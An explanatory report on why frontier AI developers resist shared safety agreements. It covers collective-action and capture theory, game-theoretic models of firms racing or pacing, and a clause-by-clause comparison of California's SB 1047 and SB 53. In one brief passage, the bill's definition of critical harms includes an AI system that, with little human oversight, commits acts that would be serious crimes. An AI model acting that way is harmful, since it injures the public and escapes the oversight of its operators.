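# Industry resistance to shared AI safety agreements, and who represents the public in them

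## Why a few firms can outweigh a large public

A shared AI safety agreement is a law, code, treaty or pledge that puts the same safety duties on several competing developers of artificial intelligence. The duties may limit what a company builds or releases, require it to run certain tests first, or make it disclose what it knows about the dangers of its systems. Most of the burden falls on the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly everyone benefits from a lower chance of accidents and misuse, but the benefit to any one person is small or uncertain. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of imbalance in other industries since the 1960s. Their work gives good reason to expect that the firms will often get their way, with some exceptions.

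These agreements vary widely in strength. A pledge is a public promise that companies can later drop, such as the voluntary AI commitments the White House announced in 2023. A code of practice is more detailed, and companies usually choose whether to sign it, although a regulator may treat a signature as a sign that the company is obeying an underlying law. A statute covers every company that meets its definitions, whether or not the company agrees to it. A treaty binds governments, and it applies to companies only once those governments pass laws to carry it out.

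An agreement is binding, whatever it is called, if someone outside the company can impose a penalty for breaking it, such as a fine, a court order or a ban on sales. A statute that nobody has the power to enforce is therefore closer to a pledge than it looks. A company that dislikes a rule can oppose either the duty or the penalty, and opposing the penalty may draw less attention.

### Who organises and who does not

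In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. His argument depends on the idea of a collective good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not they helped to obtain it. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in an industry, and a safety rule is one for the public. People in a very large group contribute nothing because they can see that their own contribution would make no noticeable difference, and that they will benefit anyway if others obtain the good. Olson argued that this holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

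Larger groups have more trouble acting on a shared interest, for three reasons that add up. Each person who acts keeps a smaller fraction of the total gain. Any one member, or any handful of them, is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost for the rest. Organising also costs more, because somebody has to find the members, bargain over who pays what and staff an office before the group obtains anything.

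Olson sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost itself. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but there are few enough members that each notices whether the others are paying, so they may reach a deal. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices a missing contribution. It stays inactive unless someone supplies a "selective incentive", meaning a reward that only contributors get or a punishment that only non-contributors suffer. Trade associations are easier to organize because they have few members and offer them private services such as credit references and trade statistics.

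Olson's evidence was mostly descriptive. In one count of American lobbying organisations, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers had no comparable lobby. These counts fit the theory, but they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that businesses have more money.

In Olson's account, business as a whole is itself a large latent group, and its general associations had a poor record. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as 5.5 million dollars a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed. Single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general lost on social welfare and progressive taxation. For AI, this suggests that developers should do best on definitions, thresholds and exemptions that hardly anyone else follows, and worse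 on questions the whole country is arguing about. Olson also noted that people will vote for a cause to which they would never give money or time, because voting requires so little of either.

Later writers have had deeper doubts about Olson's theory. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), an online essay that borrows Olson's title, describes how Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers*, a book on the political power of weak interests, led Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution to consider seriously that history had weakened Olson's case. Olson himself thought his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic and religious organisations. That leaves a sizeable gap, because much of the advocacy on AI safety comes from groups that depend on philanthropic grants.

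### The arithmetic of a fight

An invented example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $400 million each, or $2 billion in all, and would be worth $10 billion to a public of 330 million people. The rule is worth having because the gain is five times the cost, but that gain comes to only about $30 a person. If they were certain their money would decide the outcome, each firm would spend up to $400 million to defeat the rule and each citizen up to about $30 to save it.

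The outcome is uncertain, so suppose that 20 million dollars of campaigning, by either side, shifts the chance that the rule passes by ten percentage points, and that smaller sums shift it in proportion. A single firm that spends the 20 million cuts its expected loss by 40 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four paid nothing. This makes the firms what Olson calls a privileged group. Each dollar spent cuts the lone firm's expected loss by two dollars and the five firms' combined expected loss by ten. If the public could act as one body, its expected return would be fifty dollars on each dollar. But a citizen acting alone gets back about fifteen millionths of a cent on a dollar, so the rational contribution is nothing. Even learning about the rule is hardly worthwhile, because an hour spent reading it costs many people about as much in wages as the rule is worth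 to them.

The result depends on the assumptions. If 20 million dollars bought only four percentage points, a lone firm would save 16 million, less than it spent, while the five together would save 80 million. They would then need an agreement to share the bill, which is the job of a trade association. Some firms might also accept a limit if they trusted their rivals not to race ahead. The example also assumes that each citizen counts only their own 30 dollars. A donor who cares about the whole public's 10 billion faces the fifty-to-one return, which helps explain why some people pay for advocacy that benefits strangers.

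### When an industry wants the rule

Firms do not always resist regulation. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit. He thought exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, were few. An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than subsidies, because new firms would otherwise enter and share the money. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start up since its creation in 1938.

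Stigler's account of why voters allow this resembles Olson's. Learning about a policy takes time, and the loss a voter would avoid is too small to justify the effort. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents and wins few votes. Opposition works where the people who would lose are few and cohesive. Veterinarians, whose customers are mostly livestock farmers, obtained licensing laws later in states with more livestock per rural resident. Stigler's statistics on other occupations were weaker, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

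Fifty years on, an assessment in ProMarket concluded that Stigler's most famous line claims too much. The economist Sam Peltzman offered a milder version, recounted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can be good for health or safety and still favour large firms. American law requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, an expense that big established companies bear more easily than small innovators do. An AI safety test could have the same effect, so a large developer might dislike paying for it but still welcome the disadvantage to a smaller rival.

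### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson found room for both patterns, the industry that fights a rule and the industry that seeks one. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a page on the book that Wilson edited in 1980, he thought the prominent economic theories of regulation misguided and sent students into government agencies to test them. His own scheme, as Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes it, classifies a change of policy by whether its costs and its benefits are concentrated or dispersed. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a handout on a Stanford University site, gives an example of each combination:

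| Who bears the cost | Who gets the benefit | Type of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Telecommunications |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |
| Many | A few | Client | Rivers and harbours |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare |

A binding limit on frontier developers belongs with entrepreneurial politics, because a few firms bear the burden and nearly everyone benefits. Such rules should be hard to pass, as the firms have strong reasons to oppose them and the beneficiaries hardly notice them. But a rule's details can move it into another category. If it includes a licence that only large developers can afford, part of the cost passes to smaller rivals and to customers, and the result looks more like client politics. If it pits developers against another organised industry, both sides have concentrated interests.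 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists many industries whose interests AI could threaten, including education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, and any of them might press a regulator for reasons unrelated to safety. A general slowdown in AI would come closer to majoritarian politics, because every user would lose something and everyone would gain a little protection.

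A disaster can help an entrepreneurial rule pass despite opposition from firms, because it makes a vague benefit vivid to many people at once. Oil spills late in 1969 spurred Congress to pass the Water Quality Improvement Act of 1970 over the oil industry's concerted opposition. The Act made petroleum companies liable for damage and clean-up, though Congress lowered the ceiling on that liability so that ship operators could still buy insurance.

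A political entrepreneur can have a similar effect without a disaster. This is someone, often a legislator or campaigner, who takes up the cause of an unorganised public in return for votes, reputation or the satisfaction of winning. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the standard example. But entrepreneurs depend on public attention, which tends to fade before officials write the detailed rules, while the firms' lawyers remain involved throughout.

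### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards a special interest and away from the public. It doesn't have to involve corruption. Many people associate the idea with Stigler, but his article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a popular account of how self-interested and well-intentioned groups can support the same law. Baptists wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. R Street, a think tank whose analysts prefer private governance of AI to public regulation, applies this pattern to AI safety. It argues that campaigners, many of them sincere, make the moral case for strict rules, while large developers support those rules to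 raise their rivals' costs. R Street adds that fierce competition among developers gives the incumbents a motive to seek protection.

A motive is weak evidence of capture, though. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has cautioned that a rule that suits an industry does not by itself prove capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues adapt a test from Carpenter and other scholars. An outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that the industry exerted on policymakers through particular channels. A developer's support for a safety law is therefore little evidence of capture until someone shows that the law goes against the public interest. That can be hard to show, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals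 for AI regulation.

Dickinson (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion from the same theory in *Law Proofing the Future*. Citing Olson and Stigler, he expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules that legislators write for them, so he would mostly rely on the general law of injury, contract and crime instead. But companies also lobby to have no new rules, and an argument from capture has to account for their power to prevent a statute as well as their power to distort one.

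### What experts reported about AI companies

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues also held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, about how AI companies influence American policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with experts at European and British think tanks. The interviewees looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

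| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding, computing power and posts that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
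| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for candidates, invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of bodies such as standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

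Interviewees worried most often that companies decide what the argument is about. Companies tell officials, for instance, that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or they turn a dispute into a technical one in which they hold most of the data. Ordinary lobbying was the next most common worry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. Donations ranked low, but one more interviewee expected them to matter later. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) concerns another route, the public comments that outsiders use to give regulators evidence.

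These experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is closer to what Olson's theory would suggest than to R Street's account. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought that developers were not yet seeking such protection because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason applied in early 2024 but stops applying as sales grow. Another thought that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Interviewees agreed that companies sometimes ask for regulation but disagreed about why. One believed that some companies put public safety first. Another suspected that large firms want the law to copy what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money to catch up.

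The counts reflect what experts considered important and do not measure how far any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

### Five questions for each case

Telling capture from ordinary bargaining requires the same few facts about every agreement.

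1. What was to be binding? A duty without an outside penalty gives a company much less to fight about.
2. Who stood to lose? The answer may include smaller developers, investors or other industries as well as the frontier developers, and some large firms may stand to gain.
3. How did they resist? Open lobbying leaves records, while agenda-setting and the withholding of information leave few.
4. Who spoke for the public? It matters who paid them, and whether they were still present when the details were under negotiation.
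5. How did the text change? A comparison of drafts can show whether the duty, the definitions or the penalty gave way, and whose objections each change answered.

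## When competing developers would keep to a shared limit

Frontier developers share an interest in weak rules, but they also compete, and a firm that would fight a limit on itself alone may welcome one that also binds its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective action problem like the one Olson studied, but among a handful of companies. Every firm may prefer that all of them test thoroughly and delay risky releases, yet each expects to gain by being a little less careful than the rest. When one firm cuts its testing to move faster, the others fall behind unless they cut theirs. Once they all have, their competitive positions are much the same as before, but their products are more dangerous.

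An invented example shows why two firms might both be careless even though both would earn more if both were careful. Suppose each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 4. Each firm then earns 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose customers leave a careless firm whenever a careful rival is available, which cuts the 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better choice for a firm that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful, so the remaining obstacle is trust. Even without that customer pressure, a fine of more than 1 on any careless firm would achieve more, because each firm would then earn more by being careful whatever its rival did.

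Askell and colleagues list five things that make developers more likely to cooperate: trust that others will reciprocate, a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss from being the only careful firm, a small gain from being the only careless one, and a large shared loss when everyone is careless. They argue that drug companies, which also want to reach the market early, probably avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers already penalize them for failures. AI developers face weaker pressure from all three. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

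All this assumes that being early gives a firm a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and see how the market develops. When they do, firms have less reason to rush and less need for an agreement.

### Racing and pacing

Formal work on the problem began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. In most versions of the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to one another and how much they know about one another's capabilities.

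Those teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The paper dates from September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together, and it examines when the two firms would do so without a government's help. A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability, and a pause adds nothing.

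A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Neither firm faces any risk while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both face the same risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good, and that risk may grow as it moves further above. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Firms discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*.

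Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait for the other firm. Once they are level, the firms go at full speed if they are below the safety threshold, move at the same speed as the threshold if they are on it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they go at full speed, because they would lose more than they would gain by waiting for safety to catch up.

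A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing its own while the other's stays the same. Which pairs qualify depends on the "effective hazard", defined as the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. There are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium. Permanent pacing is not, because either firm could break away and be sure of at least the racing payoff.
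- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When both firms slow from full speed to the safety speed, each loses growth from its own progress but avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress. Each firm's net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α a year. When the risk falls between these two amounts, it justifies slowing down only if both firms do so.

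### A worked example

In the simplest case, the risk above the threshold is constant, so the effective hazard equals that risk. Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.10), the safety speed is 0.4 and the discount rate is 0.15. If two firms start on the threshold and both pace, their profits grow by 4 percent a year at no risk, and that future is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.04), or 9.1 times today's yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + risk), or 14.3 times today's yearly profit at a yearly risk of 2 percent and 6.7 times at 10 percent. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a yearly risk of 6 percent.

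This compares what the firms get when both behave alike, and by itself it does not settle which equilibrium occurs. The answer depends on α and β separately as well as on the difference between them:

| Yearly risk | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria if α = 0.20, β = 0.10 | Equilibria if α = 0.15, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 9.1 | Racing | Racing |
| 7% | 8.3 | 9.1 | Both | Both |
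| 10% | 6.7 | 9.1 | Both | Pacing |
| 13% | 5.6 | 9.1 | Pacing | Pacing |

With the higher α and β, firms facing a 10 percent risk would each be more than a third better off if both paced. Yet if each expects the other to race, its best choice is to race too. A shared safety agreement would be most likely to work in this case, since it would only have to assure each firm that the other will pace. At a 2 percent risk, it would have to make both firms pace when neither wants to.

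Delay makes agreement harder. If two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold, the same formulas give the longest pause they would accept while safety catches up, which is about 2.6 years at 10 percent risk and ten months at 7 percent. Faster safety research makes agreement easier because the firms can stay safe with a smaller slowdown. Raising the safety speed from 0.4 to 0.7 would lower the risk at which pacing is in the firms' interest from 6 percent to 3 percent.

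### Retaliation and hidden models

Firms could try to enforce a limit themselves by threatening to race forever if anyone breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. In the example, this condition gives the same 6 percent threshold, so the threat cannot hold firms to a limit when they would prefer mutual racing. At 2 percent risk, a firm that breaks the limit gains 5.2 years of today's profit even if its rival retaliates at once. An outside penalty would have to cost the firm at least that much. A ban on sales might do so, but a fine would need to be very large.

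Other industries' attempts to regulate themselves also suggest that outside penalties matter. Askell and colleagues contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

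Retaliation also requires the rival to notice the breach. AI companies build and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it in public. In their model, a firm can race unseen for the length of that lag. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both have the same top speed.

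Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it survives any lag. In between, it survives only up to a maximum lag. With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, that maximum is almost nine years when the risk is 10 percent, 19 months at 7 percent and under four months at 6.2 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access inside a developer, could shorten the lag. They also assume that a model creates no risk until its public release, which favors companies that already use unreleased models.

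More openness isn't always safer. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. The teams there learn how strong their rivals are before making one final choice, whereas firms in the newer model see what their rivals do and can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart. It found that if news of a stop travels too slowly, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes, but faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

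The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not bound to race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh show that when trust is too low, every equilibrium of that model ends in disaster. Their paper opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both remarks fit the middle region, where firms would slow down together but not alone. They are weak evidence that the companies are in that region, because an executive who preferred racing could say the same without giving anything up.

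### The public's stake

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model treat a disaster as the end of their own earnings and ignore what anyone else loses. The two economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of those wider losses.

This report extends the paper's worked example to show how much this matters. Suppose a disaster would also cost people outside the two firms 100 times the firms' combined yearly profit today. At a yearly risk of 2 percent and the same discount rate, the expected cost is 100 × 0.02/(0.15 + 0.02), or 11.8. Including that cost reduces the value of racing to 14.3 − 11.8 = 2.5, compared with 9.1 for pacing, so the public would want pacing even though the firms want to race.

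With an outside loss of that size, pacing would benefit the public once the yearly risk reached about 1.2 percent, but it would benefit the firms only once the risk reached 6 percent. Between those levels, a voluntary agreement to pace would break down even if every company were honest about the risk and could monitor its rivals perfectly.

The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. At 2 percent risk, racing loses its advantage once the outside loss exceeds about 44 years of the firms' profit. Users also gain from faster progress, and if their gains matched the firms' profits, that threshold would double to about 88 years. Discounting the outside loss at 5 percent a year instead of 15 would have the opposite effect, raising its expected cost from 11.8 to 28.6. Making developers liable for the harm would narrow the gap, but a disaster that wipes out a company's profits may also leave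 it unable to pay.

### Which firms have most to lose

Two identical firms want the same limit, but real developers differ, and the terms of a limit determine which of them loses most. A leader stands to lose most from a limit that holds it back while others catch up, as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, a leader one year ahead earns 35 percent more than its rival. If it stands still until the rival draws level, its own profit falls by about 10 percent and the rival's rises by 22 percent. At 7 percent risk, a leader on the safety threshold would wait only for a rival less than about eleven months behind. It would resist a capability ceiling set near its own best model, and might prefer a freeze that kept every developer in place.

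Theories differ on whether agreement is harder when the front-runners are close. Askell and colleagues expect it to be, because a firm then has more to gain by cutting corners when the others do not. In their model, firms compete for the extra reward of being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits and the competition has no end point, so a firm loses little by giving up a narrow lead. Which model fits AI better depends on whether an early breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage, and nobody knows that yet.

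A ban on new training runs, or a single speed limit for all developers, would lock in the leader's advantage, so a follower should prefer a ceiling that leaves it room to advance. It also has reason to object to tests and audits that cost every company the same amount, as small drug innovators do in Peltzman's argument.

An open-weight developer publishes the numerical parameters of its models for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, patch faults or withdraw the model after an accident, but an open-weight developer cannot do this for copies that others have downloaded. It would therefore resist any duty to do these things, as well as liability for what strangers do with altered copies. It would also worry about needing approval before release, although that is the public's last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. Fudenberg and Koh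 mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Open-weight developers have an obvious interest in that argument, but it may still be right.

A firm about to sell shares has only months to convince investors that it will grow. It would resist an open-ended pause and any duty to publish alarming test results before the sale, but it might accept the same terms if they took effect later. Impatience does not change Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs when the risk is constant. If the risk rises as firms get further ahead of safety, impatience makes racing more attractive, because the greatest danger comes later. Well-informed buyers would pay less for shares exposed to that danger, so the temptation to race is greatest when buyers know least about it. A company can be in two of these positions at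 once, for example as a leader preparing to list its shares.

### More firms, rival states and lobbying

Agreement probably becomes harder with more than two firms. However, one result in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms. If every firm can immediately see when another stops, each can stop at a certain point knowing that the rest will follow. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race towards human-level general AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

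*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which firms imitate whichever strategy has been earning more. When the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, two careless firms do worse than two careful ones if carelessness brings more than a 33 percent chance of losing everything. Yet carelessness spreads unless that chance exceeds 78 percent. The range between these figures widens with more racers, because a larger group is more likely to include one reckless firm, which then wins. The paper concludes that regulation helps only inside this range, and that where the risk is lower it would do harm by slowing useful innovation. But it measures welfare as the racers' average payoff, so it too leaves out the public's losses.

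An agreement could also reduce what firms gain by beating their rivals, so that they take fewer risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong race a promise by firms to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. If they sign before a clear leader emerges, the right clause can often make the winner's AI fully safe and leave every firm better off. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, and a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

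*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between governments, in which two states choose whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If both think losing control of it would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. But Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. Companies can cite that possibility to oppose a domestic limit, even when they would gladly accept an international one.

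Lobbying is the most important omission from Fudenberg and Koh's model for a shared safety agreement. The firms in the model choose only how fast to go. They cannot pay to weaken a penalty, dispute where the safety threshold lies or persuade officials that the risk is 2 percent when it is really 10. In the worked example, blocking a limit at 2 percent risk is worth 5.2 years of profit to each firm, enough to fund extensive lobbying.

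## California: a strict bill vetoed and a lighter one passed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Developers, investors and business groups campaigned against it through the summer, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill. Comparing the two bills helps to show which duties the industry minded most, because Wiener wrote both and they had many of the same opponents.

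### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

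The duties aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage, and deaths or damage on that scale from an AI system that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

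Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it, or used it internally for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. The limit on internal use would have covered unreleased models, which, in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, let a firm race unseen.

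The vetoed bill would have required each developer to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and to have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported dangers.

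The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Fines that size would not have deterred the firms in the previous section's worked example. Damages and court orders, which the bill also allowed, could have cost a company far more.

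The bill's opponents objected most to liability and to enforcement before anyone had been harmed. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, as saying that "liability is alien to tech". Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote lawmakers long letters but said little in them about the whistleblower rules.

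### Who took which side

Google opposed the bill unless it was amended, warning that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta raised "concerns". More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open AI software, shared the bill's aims but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed the bill.

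The bill's supporters included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that at least 113 current and former employees of five AI companies signed a letter of support in September. Some staff favoured a rule that their employers fought, so a firm's position did not represent everyone who worked there.

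Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, which is sympathetic to the bill, reports that one of them, Zoe Lofgren, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. The money is a possible motive, but it doesn't settle whether her objections were sound.

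### Checking the objections against the text

Opponents argued most often that the bill would hurt small companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote in early August that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The final text defines a developer more narrowly, as someone who trains a covered model or whose fine-tuning exceeds limits on both computing power and cost. A startup that adapted a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars would have had no obligations. The firm's objection to the $100 million threshold was stronger, because some startups in its own portfolio had raised well over that sum to train models, and the bill had no exemption for companies with little revenue.

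Y Combinator claimed in its letter that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The version of the bill then before lawmakers made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to guesses about future risks, and that their lawyers would respond by listing every danger imaginable. The August amendments removed the perjury provision. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says that some disagreements came from possible misreadings of the text, and that these influenced the last round of amendments.

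The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups asked for a veto in September, after those amendments. They complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". But the final bill required reasonable care, and courts would have had to consider how good a company's protocol was, how faithfully the company followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence even if a disaster followed.

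The complaint about open models is stronger. Lofgren, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for other people's misuse, and that nobody would build a business on a system with a "kill switch". The final bill would have required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. A business that rented access to a hosted model could still have lost that access. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor altered copies enabled critical harm, and an open-weight developer has few ways to do that after release.

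The scope of this duty is unclear. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap, malicious fine-tuning that worried both sides. The exclusion may have been a drafting error.

Lofgren and Meta both objected that the science was too young. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms to adhere to guidance nobody had yet written, but the final text required them only to "consider" such guidance. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because an auditor or a court would have had to judge "reasonable care" with few agreed tests.

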